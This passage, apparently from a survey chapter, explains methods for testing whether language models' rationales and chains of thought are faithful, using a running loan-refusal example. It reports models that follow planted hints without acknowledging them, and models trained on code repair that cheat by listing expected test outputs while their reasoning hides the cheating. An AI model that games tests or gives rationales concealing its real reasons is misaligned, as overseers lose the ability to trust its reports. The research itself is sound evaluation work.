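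Replacing values instead of deleting them solves this problem because the input stays complete. Ge and colleagues try every combination of alternative values for the features an explanation cites until the answer flips. They then divide the share of inputs whose answers flip by the average size of the edit, so an explanation scores well if small changes to the features it cites alter many answers. In the loan case, the experimenter changes the applicant's time in her job from "14 months" to "6 years". The experimenter still has to check that the new file makes sense, because a 19-year-old is unlikely to have spent six years in her job. Drawing the altered files from real applications avoids some of these problems.

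### Inserting words

A free-text rationale can use words that appear nowhere in the input, so an experimenter may have nothing to delete. Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023), in *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*, add words instead. If $W$ is the set of words inserted into input $x$ to make $x'$, and $e'$ is the explanation that the model $f$ gives for its new answer, the explanation counts as unfaithful when

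$$f(x') \neq f(x) \quad \text{and} \quad W \cap e' = \varnothing.$$

In one item, the model has to label how a description of a man in a black suit relates to the statement "A tall person in a suit". It answers "neutral", since the man may or may not be tall. When the researchers change "a suit" to "a blue suit" in the statement, the answer becomes "contradiction", but the explanation, "A man is not a tall person", doesn't include the word "blue", which changed the answer.

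Atanasova and colleagues ran the test on versions of T5-base, a small language model, that they had trained to answer and explain. They inserted random adjectives and adverbs into each item, and also tried insertions from a second model trained to find words that change the answer. In one set-up on commonsense questions, at least one insertion changed the answer for 67.45% of items. The new explanation left out the inserted words in 87.54% of those cases, or 59.04% of all items. Across four set-ups and three datasets, this share of all items ranged from 31.05% to 59.04%.

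These totals depend on how many insertions the researchers try. They tried four positions per item and four candidates at each, and they note that a wider search could find more failures. Totals from two laboratories are comparable only if both use the same search. The researchers also warn that an inserted word might change the answer by shifting the model's focus to another part of the input. They presume this is rare and think the explanation should mention the insertion even then.

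Inserting random words can produce odd sentences. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) instead uses a GPT model to generate the inserted adjective or adverb. This makes the sentences more coherent, but limits the test to words the GPT model is likely to generate.

Atanasova and colleagues devised a second test, which rebuilds the input from the stated reasons and checks whether the model gives the same answer. It resembles ERASER's sufficiency score but works for free text. On a task of spotting which of two sentences defies common sense, 22.7% to 40.3% of explanations failed, depending on the set-up. Rebuilding the input is difficult. On a dataset of logical relations between sentences, the researchers managed it for fewer than half the items, and only because many explanations there follow fixed templates. A lender could try something similar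 by writing an application that contains only 14 months in a job, though the model might reject such a bare application for other reasons.

### Checking whether mentions track effects

A model can pass the insertion test every time by repeating the whole input as its explanation. Siegel, Camburu and colleagues (2024) pointed out this weakness in *The Probabilities Also Matter* and noted that the test also ignores the size of an edit's effect. An edit that moves an answer's probability from 49% to 51% counts as influential, while one that moves it from 1% to 49% does not.

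Their alternative, the Correlational Counterfactual Test (CCT), measures whether explanations mention influential edits more often than edits with little effect. For edit $i$, let $E_i$ be 1 if the explanation mentions the edited factor and 0 if it does not. The effect $I_i$ is the total variation distance between the model's probabilities before the edit, $P_i$, and after it, $Q_i$:

$$I_i = \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_{c} |P_i(c) - Q_i(c)|,$$

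where $c$ runs over the possible answers. The score is the ordinary correlation between the two:

$$\text{CCT} = \frac{\sum_i (E_i - \bar{E})(I_i - \bar{I})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (E_i - \bar{E})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (I_i - \bar{I})^2}}.$$

With only two answers, $I_i$ is just the change in the probability of refusal. Suppose that the four edits to the loan file change it by 0.8 (employment), 0.7 (postcode), 0.1 (credit card) and 0 (phone number). The mean is 0.4. The rationale names employment and the credit card, so the values of $E$ are 1, 0, 1 and 0, with a mean of 0.5. The numerator is

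$$(0.5)(0.4) + (-0.5)(0.3) + (0.5)(-0.3) + (-0.5)(-0.4) = 0.1,$$

the denominator is $\sqrt{1} \times \sqrt{0.5} \approx 0.71$, and the CCT is about 0.14. Other rationales for the same refusal would score as follows:

| Factors that the rationale names | Share of influential factors named | CCT | phi-CCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employment, credit card | 0.5 | 0.14 | 0 |
| Employment, postcode, credit card | 1 | 0.65 | 0.58 |
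| Employment, postcode | 1 | 0.99 | 1 |
| All four | 1 | Undefined | Undefined |

The share of influential factors named is one minus the insertion test's measure, so higher is better. It cannot distinguish the last three rationales, but the CCT can. The CCT gives no credit for naming every factor, because a mention that never varies cannot correlate with anything.

Siegel and colleagues introduced the phi-CCT in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, which extended the work to 75 models. The phi-CCT records whether the answer changed instead of the size of the effect, so it does not need the model's probabilities, which commercial providers often withhold. Across their experiments, it accounted for 92% of the variance in the CCT.

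Both correlations have a less obvious flaw, in that they depend on how many of the edits happen to matter. Let TPR be the share of influential edits that explanations mention, FPR the share of non-influential edits that they mention, and $k$ the ratio of influential to non-influential edits. Then

$$\text{phi-CCT} = \frac{\sqrt{k}\,(\text{TPR} - \text{FPR})}{\sqrt{(k \cdot \text{TPR} + \text{FPR})\,\big(k(1-\text{TPR}) + 1 - \text{FPR}\big)}}.$$

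A model with a TPR of 0.6 and an FPR of 0.2 scores 0.41 if half the edits matter ($k = 1$), but 0.21 if one edit matters for every twenty that do not ($k = 0.05$), although its explanations are no worse. This is a practical problem because random insertions rarely change an answer. To fix it, Siegel and colleagues propose F-AUROC. They prompt the model for explanations at several levels of detail, plot TPR against FPR for each level, and take the area under the resulting curve. In the example above, a single level of detail gives an F-AUROC of 0.70, whatever the value of $k$. A score of 0.5 means that whether an explanation mentions an edit gives no information about the edit's effect.

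On all these metrics, larger models scored higher within each family. Siegel and colleagues caution that this does not necessarily mean larger models report their own processes better. If a task has one natural solution, a capable model will tend to use it, and a model that imitates human explanations will tend to describe it, so the description would be accurate by coincidence. This coincidence is less likely in lending, where a model might rely on the postcode but cite employment because a credit officer would.

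Deciding whether an explanation mentions an edit is also hard. Their program searches for the inserted word, so it misses synonyms and gives credit even when the explanation dismisses the edit, as in "the postcode is irrelevant to this decision". They tried replacing the program with a language model, but early results suggested that it could introduce its own errors.

### Testing whole concepts

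People give reasons in terms of concepts such as "unstable income", which may correspond to several lines in a file. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton and colleagues (2025) moved the test to the level of concepts. Their method uses a second language model to write realistic counterfactuals and a Bayesian hierarchical model to estimate how much each concept matters, according to *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi, 2026). A hierarchical model pools information across questions, which makes the estimate for each question more stable.

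Bolla and colleagues use a simpler measure in their own study. They gave 150 questions from a medical licensing benchmark to GPT-4o-mini and five open-weight models, and each model cited key clinical concepts along with its answer. The researchers removed the explicit mention of one concept at a time and asked again. For model $m$, question $q$ and cited concepts $C$, the Causal Faithfulness Score is

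$$\text{CFS}(q, m) = \frac{|\{c \in C : A(q \setminus c) \neq A(q)\}|}{|C|},$$

where $A$ is the model's answer. By their headline figure, only 23.3% of cited concepts were causally necessary. The model-by-model results average about 25%, so the exact figure is slightly uncertain.

The paper's worked example raises a bigger doubt. GPT-4o-mini read a case about a newborn with a cleft palate and a heart defect, and cited five concepts. The paper reports that removing three of them changed the answer, which gives a CFS of 0.60. But two of those three, "DiGeorge syndrome" and "hypoparathyroidism", are conclusions the model drew, and neither term appears in the case as the paper summarises it. The paper does not explain what the researchers removed from the question to test these two. If they removed nothing, the answer changed without any change to the question.

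Answers did change by themselves quite often. The researchers also put each unaltered question to each model ten times, and measured how often the model gave the same answer. Setting the remainder beside the CFS gives a rough baseline:

| Model | Runs that differed with no edit | Removals that changed the answer |
|---|---|---|
| OpenBioLLM | 27% | 28% |
| GLM-4.7 | 17% | 28% |
| MiniMax | 9% | 13% |
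| GPT-4o-mini | 8% | 25% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 8% | 33% |
| MedGemma | 4% | 23% |

If the removal runs used the same sampling settings, random variation could account for about half of the average effect and nearly all of the effect in OpenBioLLM. The study does not correct for this.

The same problem affects its most striking result, which the researchers call the correctness paradox. The CFS was 0.212 when the model's answer was right and 0.398 when it was wrong, and it fell as answers became more consistent. Bolla and colleagues suggest that models reach correct answers by shortcuts and rationalise them afterwards. But a model that gives inconsistent answers to a hard question will often change its answer whatever the experimenter removes. On the questions where MedGemma was least consistent, the answer changed after 90% of removals. Easy questions may also contain several clues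 that each point to the right answer, so that removing one doesn't change it.

Repeated runs fix the noise, at a cost. The experimenter runs the original and the edited copy $n$ times each and compares the refusal rates $p_1$ and $p_2$. The standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n} + \frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}.$$

With 20 runs of each version and refusal rates of 0.9 and 0.7, the difference of 0.2 has a 95% margin of error of about 0.24, so it could be due to chance. With 100 runs of each, the margin shrinks to 0.11. Edits that should not matter, such as a new phone number, also help check how far the answer drifts. Siegel and colleagues warn that treating several edits to one file as independent evidence makes the results look more precise than they are.

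### Planting a hint

The hint method adds a factor that should have no bearing on the right answer. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin and colleagues (2023) arranged the worked examples in a prompt so that the correct option was always (A). Models then tended to choose (A) on new questions and justified it in their chains of thought without mentioning the pattern. In the loan case, the lender could add a note from a colleague who would refuse the application. If the model then changes its approval to a refusal but cites only employment in its rationale, it has failed to acknowledge the hint.

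The usual score is an acknowledgement rate:

$$\frac{\text{cases where the model switches to the hinted answer and mentions the hint}}{\text{cases where the model switches to the hinted answer}}.$$

*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) reported that DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to write long chains of thought before it answers, mentioned the hint in 39% of the cases where it switched to the hinted answer. The figure depends partly on who or what judges whether a text mentions the hint. It also applies to planted hints, and doesn't imply that 61% of the model's ordinary rationales omit something important. Some switches may be accidental, in which case the rationale is right not to mention the hint. The experimenter can estimate how many by running the question repeatedly without the hint and counting how often the model still picks the hinted answer.

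The method works only if the model follows the hint. Suppose one model switches to the hinted answer on 400 of 1,000 questions and acknowledges the hint in 156 of those cases (39%). A stronger model switches on only ten and acknowledges the hint in four (40%), so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 12% to 74%. Those ten are also likely to be unusual questions, the ones the stronger model was least sure about.

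Reporting the number of switches next to the rate shows when there are too few to measure. Harder questions or subtler hints may restore enough switches, but the new rate will not be comparable with the old one. If a model ignores every hint, the test provides no evidence about whether its rationales are candid, so the lender should not record the result as a pass.

### Asking the model what would change its answer

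Instead of choosing the edit, an experimenter can ask the model to write a version of the input, with as few changes as possible, that would have received a different answer. The reply is a prediction about the model's own behaviour, which anyone with access to the model can check by running it on the new version. Randl and colleagues did this in 2024 with three small models, and found that the share of counterfactuals that really flipped the answer varied enormously:

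| Model | Food-recall notices | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 11% | 39% |
| Gemma 7B | 41% | 95% |
| Llama 3 8B | 29% | 94% |

When the models failed on food recalls, they usually found the important word but did not edit it in a way that would change the hazard class. Gemma put "salmonella" in bold, and Llama replaced it with "e. coli", which belongs to the same class. The film-review task had only two possible answers, so the target was obvious. Naming the desired class in the prompt might help with the recalls.

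Randl and colleagues returned to the question in their 2025 article, *Mind the Gap*, with models of up to 70 billion parameters and three tasks. They again found that self-generated counterfactuals do not necessarily change the model's prediction. Their repair is to generate many varied candidates and keep those that pass a check. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the number needed for a 95% chance of at least one success is

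$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1 - p)},$$

rounded up. That is 26 attempts at the 11% success rate of Gemma 2B on recalls, and 6 at the 41% rate of Gemma 7B. In their experiments, the method was on average 16 times faster than SHAP, a standard way of scoring how much each part of an input contributes. A counterfactual that passes the check is a true statement about the model's behaviour. It is not evidence that the model knew its own reasons, because the experimenter has discarded the wrong guesses.

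Passing the check doesn't make a counterfactual informative, either. "With 25 years in the job and triple the salary, you would have been approved" is probably true of the lender's model, but tells the applicant almost nothing. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) found that models by default made edits so large that the flip was trivial, but when they kept the edits small, the answer typically did not flip. Prompting the models to predict their own response first did not significantly improve the results. *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (2025) likewise reports that models' predictions often disagree with the counterfactuals they wrote.

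*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) found that larger models more often wrote edits that changed their own decisions. When a prompt guided the models with rationales, their edits were smaller and closer to the evidence that people would choose, but changed the models' decisions less often. A lender that tuned its prompt until credit officers liked the counterfactuals could similarly make them less accurate.

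### When several reasons are each enough

All the tests that change one factor at a time can miss real reasons when the model has more than one sufficient ground for its decision. Suppose the lender's model also refuses anyone with a recent bankruptcy, and that another applicant has a bankruptcy, 14 months in his job and postcode A. If only the bankruptcy is removed, the model still refuses him because of his employment and postcode. If only his employment is changed, to six years, it still refuses him because of the bankruptcy. A rationale that cites the bankruptcy and his employment would therefore get a CFS of 0 out of 2, the same as one that cites two irrelevant factors, even though both reasons are real and changing them together produces an approval.

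Insertion has the same weakness. Siegel and colleagues note that if an input already contains a sufficient reason, adding another equally good one will barely change the answer. Bolla and colleagues list redundant clues among the limitations of their study and recommend removing several concepts at once. The CFS can therefore be too high because of random variation or too low because of redundancy.

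A simple first fix is to change everything the rationale cites at once. ERASER's comprehensiveness score deletes all the quoted words together, and the search that Ge and colleagues use covers combinations of the cited features. If the answer then changes, at least one of the cited reasons mattered, but the test doesn't show which. If the answer stays the same, the rationale may still be right, because it could have left out another reason that is enough to produce the same answer. For example, a rationale that cited only the second applicant's employment would fail this test because the bankruptcy would keep the answer the same.

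Testing every combination of the cited concepts answers more questions than changing one at a time, but the number of runs grows quickly. Five concepts have 31 non-empty combinations, so a 150-question study would need 4,650 altered runs per model instead of 750, before any repeats to control for noise. If factors the explanation omits might also matter, the experimenter has to include them.

An experimenter can also do the reverse and add one reason to an approved file. Adding a bankruptcy to a clean file produces a refusal, so a bankruptcy is sufficient. Adding a short employment history produces a refusal only if the clean file has postcode A, so the result depends on the starting point. SHAP is based on a method that avoids that choice by averaging a factor's effect over every order in which the factors could be added. For example, an experimenter could start from a file with six years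 in the job, postcode B and no bankruptcy, and add the three adverse facts in each of the six possible orders. The bankruptcy changes the answer to "refuse" in four orders, and employment and postcode do so in one each, so their shares are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6.

These shares correctly show that all three facts contribute, but not how they combine. A reader could not tell from them that short employment is harmless in postcode B. The rule "refuse if there is a bankruptcy, or if short employment coincides with postcode A" would be a better rationale, and the lender can confirm it only by changing facts together.

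## Changing the rationale to see whether the answer depends on it

An experimenter can also leave the application alone and edit the reasoning text. If the model bases its answer on that text, cutting it short or putting an error into it should change the answer. This only works for text that comes before the answer, so suppose the lender rewrites its prompt to ask for a chain of thought. For the same applicant, the model now writes four sentences and then answers "refuse":

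1. She has applied for a three-year loan.
2. She has been in her present job for 14 months.
3. That is too short to show a stable income.
4. Her low debts do not outweigh this.

### Four edits to a chain of thought

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, introduced four edits that many later studies reuse.

| Test | What the experimenter does | Result that counts as faithful |
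|---|---|---|
| Early answering | Cuts the text off after some sentence and asks for the answer | The answer changes |
| Adding a mistake | Has a model put an error into one sentence, then lets the original model write the rest | The answer changes |
| Filler | Replaces the text with dots | The answer changes |
| Paraphrasing | Has a model reword the opening, then lets the original model write the rest | The answer stays the same |

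The first two tests look for reasoning that the model wrote when its conclusion was already settled. Lanham and colleagues call this "post-hoc" reasoning, even though it comes before the answer. In one example of an added mistake, 30% of an imaginary population own a television, 24% of those own at least four, and the model has to work out what share of the whole population owns at least four. The right answer is 7.2%. When the researchers changed 24% to 20% in the reasoning, the model evidently used the altered sentence, because it calculated 6%. That was not among the options, so it chose 4.67%.

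A model does some computation for every token (a word or part of a word) in its text, so a chain of thought might help merely by giving the model more room to compute. Lanham and colleagues first used the filler test to check this, by measuring whether dots made answers more accurate than no text. A gain would have counted against faithfulness, but they found none. Later studies turned this into a test of single cases. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* replaces the whole chain of thought with one set of three dots and counts the original text as unfaithful if the answer stays the same. Two papers that report "filler" results may therefore have measured different things.

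Paraphrasing tests whether a model has encoded information in its choice of words or punctuation, where a human reader would miss it. The other edits remove or falsify the stated reasons, but paraphrasing keeps them intact, so the answer should stay the same rather than change if it depends on what the text means.

A model that ignores its text will also pass the paraphrase test. Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, ran all four tests on GPT-2, an early and weak model. On a dataset of logical relations between sentences, it scored 0% on the first three tests and 100% on paraphrasing. Passing the paraphrase test is informative only if the model's answer also changes when an edit changes the meaning.

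### Truncating the loan model's reasoning

To run the early-answering test, the lender cuts the text after each sentence and records the probability of "refuse". Two models could write the same four sentences and produce very different numbers:

| Sentences kept | Probability of "refuse", first model | Probability of "refuse", second model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.35 | 0.86 |
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.86 |
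| 1 and 2 | 0.45 | 0.87 |
| 1 to 3 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| All four | 0.90 | 0.90 |

Deleting the whole text lowers the probability by 0.55 in the first model and 0.04 in the second. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) scores all four tests by this kind of change in probability. Lanham and colleagues compared only the answers. They plotted how often the truncated text gave the same answer as the full text against the share of the text kept, and measured the area above the curve. The first model's answer matches its final one only from the third sentence on, so the area is about 0.63 if the points are joined by straight lines. The second model always answers "refuse", so its area is zero.

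Lanham and colleagues tested a model with 175 billion parameters on eight multiple-choice tasks. Four of them show the range:

| Task | Accuracy without the text | Accuracy with the text | Area, early answering | Area, added mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra problems (AQuA) | 28% | 43% | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| Logic questions (LogiQA) | 42% | 43% | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| Text completion (HellaSwag) | 71% | 66% | 0.12 | 0.23 |
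| Easy school science (ARC) | 96% | 96% | 0.02 | 0.07 |

On the logic questions, the reasoning text often changed the model's answer but barely improved accuracy. A model can therefore use its reasoning without becoming much more accurate.

*Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio and colleagues, 2026) tracks answer probabilities sentence by sentence in three recent open-weight models. The probability typically jumps at a single sentence, which the researchers call the commitment boundary. For the first loan model, this is sentence 3. Google's Gemma 4 often reached the boundary after 13% to 23% of its reasoning, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b after 43% to 68%. The researchers call the text after the boundary "epiphenomenal", meaning it has little or no effect on the answer.

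Their follow-up suggests a weaker conclusion. They randomly altered numbers in gpt-oss-20b's solutions to competition mathematics problems. Altering 20% of the numbers before the boundary left 61% of answers unchanged, compared with 95% when they altered numbers after it. But altering half the numbers after the boundary left only 72% unchanged. The model did not need the later text to reach its answer, but errors there could still change the answer. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) similarly distinguishes between whether a model needs its chain of thought and whether a wrong one constrains what it writes next.

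Scalena and colleagues also excluded problems that the model could solve without reasoning, and those where the text barely raised the model's confidence in the correct answer. Their results therefore describe cases like the first loan model, and a lender using a similar filter would miss cases like the second.

Editing a rationale, like deleting parts of the input, can change the answer merely by making the text strange. Zaman and Srivastava give the same warning about truncation. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) reduces the problem by keeping an altered text only if the edit changes the length by at most two tokens and doesn't make the text much less probable under the model.

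### When the model can manage without the text

The second loan model refuses the loan with or without its written reasoning. That reasoning may be redundant but still accurate, because the model may go through the same steps internally before writing them down. Lanham and colleagues agree that settling on the answer early does not rule out faithfulness.

Lanham and colleagues concluded that more capable models tend to reason less faithfully. On seven of the eight tasks, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer after reasoning more often than the one with 175 billion. On addition problems, models relied less on their written reasoning when they were larger or the sums were easier. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (2024) disputes this conclusion. It found that some weak models favour particular answer options, so they give the same answer with and without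 reasoning and look unfaithful. After correcting for this, it found a strong positive linear relationship between a model's accuracy and its unfaithfulness score. The score may therefore largely measure whether the model can do the task without written reasoning.

Something similar happens within a single model. *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) cuts a chain of thought partway through and has the model write a new ending. The model reaches its original answer again more often when that answer was correct. If a researcher tests only correct answers, as some studies do, more answers will stay the same and more of the reasoning will appear not to affect them. The step-removal test may even give lower scores to more faithful reasoning, since Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026), in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, found that its scores correlate negatively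 with human labels of faithfulness.

### Comparing what drives the answer with what drives the rationale

Parcalabescu and Frank argue that all these tests, along with those that edit the input, measure self-consistency rather than faithfulness. The tests show whether a model's outputs are consistent with each other, which is necessary for an explanation to be faithful but does not prove that it is. Their own measure, CC-SHAP, goes a little further inside the model by comparing the parts of the input that drive the answer with those that drive the explanation.

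The method first uses SHAP to score how much each input token $j$ contributes to the probability of an output token. It then puts these contributions, $\phi_j$, on a common scale:

$$r_j = \frac{\phi_j}{\sum_i |\phi_i|}.$$

An explanation has many tokens, so the method averages these ratios over all of them. This produces one list of contributions for the answer, $a$, and another for the explanation, $e$. CC-SHAP is the cosine similarity of the two lists, which runs from −1 to 1:

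$$\text{CC-SHAP} = \frac{\sum_j a_j e_j}{\sqrt{\sum_j a_j^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j e_j^2}}.$$

Suppose that employment, postcode and everything else contribute 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 to the refusal, but 0.8, 0.05 and 0.15 to the rationale. The postcode has almost dropped out, yet the score is still

$$\frac{0.4 + 0.02 + 0.015}{0.648 \times 0.815} \approx 0.82.$$

An auditor would learn more from the two lists than from the single score. But even the lists don't show what a reader learns from the rationale, because a model might use the postcode while writing a sentence that mentions only employment.

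Real scores were far lower than this, with averages from −0.21 to 0.35 across three tasks and eleven models. GPT-2 had the highest average, on a task where it did no better than chance, so a high score doesn't show that a model reasons well. CC-SHAP also takes about four minutes per example, which would be slow for a lender with thousands of refusals to check.

### Removing a reason from the model's parameters

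Deleting a sentence from the reasoning does not delete the knowledge behind it. Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, therefore try to erase that knowledge from the model itself. They take one sentence of the chain of thought and train the model to find it less probable, changing only a part of each layer that seems to store facts. Then they ask the question again and have the model answer without any reasoning text. If $M$ is the original model and $M^{(i)}$ the model after erasing sentence $i$, the sentence's score is the probability lost by the original answer $y$:

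$$p(y \mid M) - p(y \mid M^{(i)}).$$

A chain of thought as a whole counts as faithful if erasing at least one of its sentences changes the answer.

To check that the method erased the intended sentence and little else, Tutek and colleagues measured how far the probability of that sentence fell, how many answers to 20 other questions from the same dataset stayed the same, and whether the model still did as well on a general knowledge exam. Exam scores hardly changed, and about 95% to 99.5% of the other answers stayed the same.

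Tutek and colleagues tried four small models on four datasets. In 12 of the 16 combinations, erasure changed more answers than adding a mistake did. For Llama 3 8B on hard school science questions, erasure changed 40% of answers and adding a mistake changed 16%. They treat the erasure figure as a lower bound on faithfulness, because when an answer survives, the erasure may have failed or the model may have had another valid route to the same answer.

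That holds only if the erasures did no other damage, and each erased sentence is another chance to change the answer by accident. On the science questions, Mistral 7B kept 96.4% of its other answers. If a chain of thought has five sentences and accidents are independent, at least one erasure would accidentally change the answer about 17% of the time ($1 - 0.964^5$). The reported figure for that model was 40%. The 17% is probably too high, since some of the other questions legitimately depend on the erased fact, but it is too large to ignore.

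The lender would also need the model's parameters and could test only cases where the model gives the same answer with and without reasoning. It could try to erase the general association between a short employment history and an unstable income, but not the applicant's 14 months of employment, which are in her file and not in the parameters.

### Faithfulness as a flow of information

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* examines whether the information that determines the answer passes through the chain of thought or bypasses it. A faithful chain of thought should be sufficient (it determines the answer), complete (the prompt adds little information about the answer once the chain of thought is known) and necessary (changing the chain of thought changes the answer).

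To measure sufficiency, a separate reference model $q$ reads the reasoning without the prompt and predicts the answer. The score is the entropy of its prediction, a measure of uncertainty:

$$H_q(y \mid r) = -\sum_y q(y \mid r) \ln q(y \mid r).$$

Lower is better. If the reference model gives "refuse" a probability of 0.95, the entropy is 0.20, against 0.69 for a coin toss.

For completeness and necessity, the researchers block parts of the model's attention while it answers. Blocking access to the prompt gives $p(y \mid r)$, and blocking access to the reasoning gives $p(y \mid x)$. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical, measures how far each differs from the normal answer:

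$$\text{KL-DE} = D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(y \mid x, r) \,\|\, p(y \mid r)\big), \qquad \text{KL-Nec} = D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(y \mid x, r) \,\|\, p(y \mid x)\big).$$

KL-DE (DE stands for "direct effect") should be low, and KL-Nec should be high. Suppose the first loan model gives "refuse" a probability of 0.90 normally, 0.85 with the file blocked and 0.35 with the reasoning blocked. Then KL-DE is 0.01 and KL-Nec is 0.66, which are both good scores.

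The last pair of measures uses gradients. For each token $t$, $g_t$ is how strongly a tiny change to the token's internal representation would affect the model's loss on its answer. The scores are the shares of this sensitivity that fall on the prompt and on the reasoning:

$$\text{Grad-DE} = \frac{\sum_{t \in x} g_t}{\sum_t g_t}, \qquad \text{Grad-Nec} = \frac{\sum_{t \in r} g_t}{\sum_t g_t}.$$

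Again, the first should be low and the second high. Both are sums over tokens, so a longer chain of thought could improve them through length alone.

The researchers checked the measures on two models, using science questions where adding a hint had changed the model's answer. Four LLM judges decided whether each chain of thought acknowledged the hint's influence. They found that it did in 89.4% of cases for Qwen3-8B and 54.3% for a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. Qwen3-8B also scored as more faithful on the entropy and gradient measures. The two models' scores on the KL measures differed clearly but did not match the predicted ranking, and the paper specifically describes KL-Nec as inverted.

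This is enough to distrust KL-Nec but only weakly supports the others. With only two models to rank, a measure that tracked nothing relevant would have an even chance of getting the order right. Grad-DE and Grad-Nec are also closely linked, since a larger share for the reasoning usually leaves a smaller share for the prompt. The standard of comparison, whether the text mentions a hint, is itself a proxy.

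KL-DE has a further problem when a model is almost certain of its answer. If the answer's normal probability is close to 1, the score is roughly minus the logarithm of its probability after blocking. If blocking the file reduces that probability to 0.01 in one case and 0.0001 in another, the answer flips in both, but the scores are 4.6 and 9.2. The researchers therefore prefer the gradient measures for confident models. These require access to the model's internals, so a lender that rents its model would have to compute the KL scores on an open substitute. KL-Nec would then show whether the substitute needs the reasoning, but the lender's own model may differ.

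### Training a model to route its answer through the text

In the same study, the researchers then tried to train models to rely on their reasoning. In standard reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems and the training software adjusts the model's parameters to make rewarded attempts more likely. The researchers kept the attempts and rewards the same and tested four ways of changing the adjustment. The most consistent method, CoT Gradient, lets only the reasoning tokens contribute directly to the adjustment. Two others block the answer's direct route to the prompt, one during the whole update and the other only in the learning signal. The fourth, FACT, disturbs the model's internal representation of the prompt.

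They first trained a small Gemma 3 model on arithmetic problems that came with a hint, which was correct 75% of the time. Ordinary training taught it to follow the hint without consistently mentioning it. All four variants raised the mention rate substantially, but that rate is inflated because it counts any chain of thought that contains the hinted number, and a correct calculation will contain it whenever the hint is right. In a more convincing check, they altered the hint either in the prompt or in the reasoning and compared the effects on the answer. Under ordinary training, the answer came to depend more on the prompt than on the reasoning, while with three of the variants it depended on the reasoning at least about as much.

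The second task was to repair faulty code, with a reward for passing visible tests. Models learned to cheat by listing the expected outputs, so they passed nearly all the visible tests but only about 32% of the hidden ones. After ordinary training, their reasoning almost never revealed the cheating, and blocking only the learning signal didn't help. Models trained with the other three variants still cheated, but their reasoning revealed it much more often.

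In the third experiment, the researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics without hints, then tested it with wrong hints. The model trained with CoT Gradient was as accurate as the one given ordinary training and followed the wrong hints about as often, but its reasoning acknowledged them more. For the lender, such training might make a shortcut easier to detect without making the decisions fairer.

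### When the answer depends on a text that omits a reason

None of this guarantees that the reasoning text states every influence. Suppose the postcode affects the loan decision by changing what the model writes. For postcode A, it writes that 14 months is too short to show a stable income, and for postcode B that 14 months of regular pay is enough. The lender can swap the two texts and see which decision follows:

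| | Reasoning written for postcode A | Reasoning written for postcode B |
|---|---|---|
| File with postcode A | Refuse | Approve |
| File with postcode B | Refuse | Approve |

The decision follows the text every time, whatever the postcode in the file. The reasoning would therefore pass the truncation and mistake tests, and could score well on sufficiency, completeness and necessity, although it never mentions the postcode. In the information-flow sense, a text is "complete" if it carries the prompt's influence on the answer, even if a reader can't find every influence in it. To detect the postcode's influence, the lender has to change the postcode and have the model write its reasoning again.

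Blocking attention may leave another gap. The model computes an internal representation of each reasoning token while it can still attend to the file. If the software only stops the answer from attending directly to the file, information about the postcode can still reach the answer through those representations, even if the written reasoning never mentions it.

*Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) tries to locate hidden influences by scoring the answer and the reasoning as a whole separately. On a set of mathematics problems, an undisclosed hint about the answer raised the answer score by 0.019 but did not raise the overall reasoning score. Undisclosed guidance about the intermediate steps raised the overall reasoning score by 0.013. A postcode that changes what the model writes resembles this guidance about steps. The shifts are small, so an auditor would need many cases to detect one.

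### Why these tests say little about a post-hoc rationale

In the lender's original set-up, the answer comes before the explanation, so no edit to the explanation can change the answer. The lender could put the explanation into a new prompt and ask the model to decide again, but that would test whether the explanation can persuade the model. A model given "her employment history is too short" might refuse even an applicant in postcode B, whom it would otherwise approve. Zaman and Srivastava therefore apply the four edits only to chains of thought.

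CC-SHAP works on both kinds of rationale because it doesn't edit the text. The erasure method could in principle work on both too, since it uses the text only to choose what to erase and then asks for the answer without it. Both methods still have the limits described above.

Asking for a chain of thought does not fully solve the lender's problem if the applicant receives a separate letter. The model might discuss the postcode in its chain of thought, refuse the loan, and then write a letter that mentions only employment. The chain of thought could pass every test here even though the letter omits the reason the applicant most needed to know. The lender can catch the omission by comparing the two texts if it has kept the chain of thought.

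## Testing whether a rationale predicts other answers

An auditor can also test a rationale's simulatability by checking whether someone who has read it correctly predicts the model's other answers. This test needs no access to the model's internals and, unlike the insertion and hint tests, doesn't require anyone to judge whether a text "mentions" a factor.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that a check on an explanation must be able to refute it. Testing the explanation's predictions meets this condition because they can turn out wrong. The paper proposes crediting an explanation in proportion to the counterfactual predictions it gets right.

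### Early tests and ALMANACS

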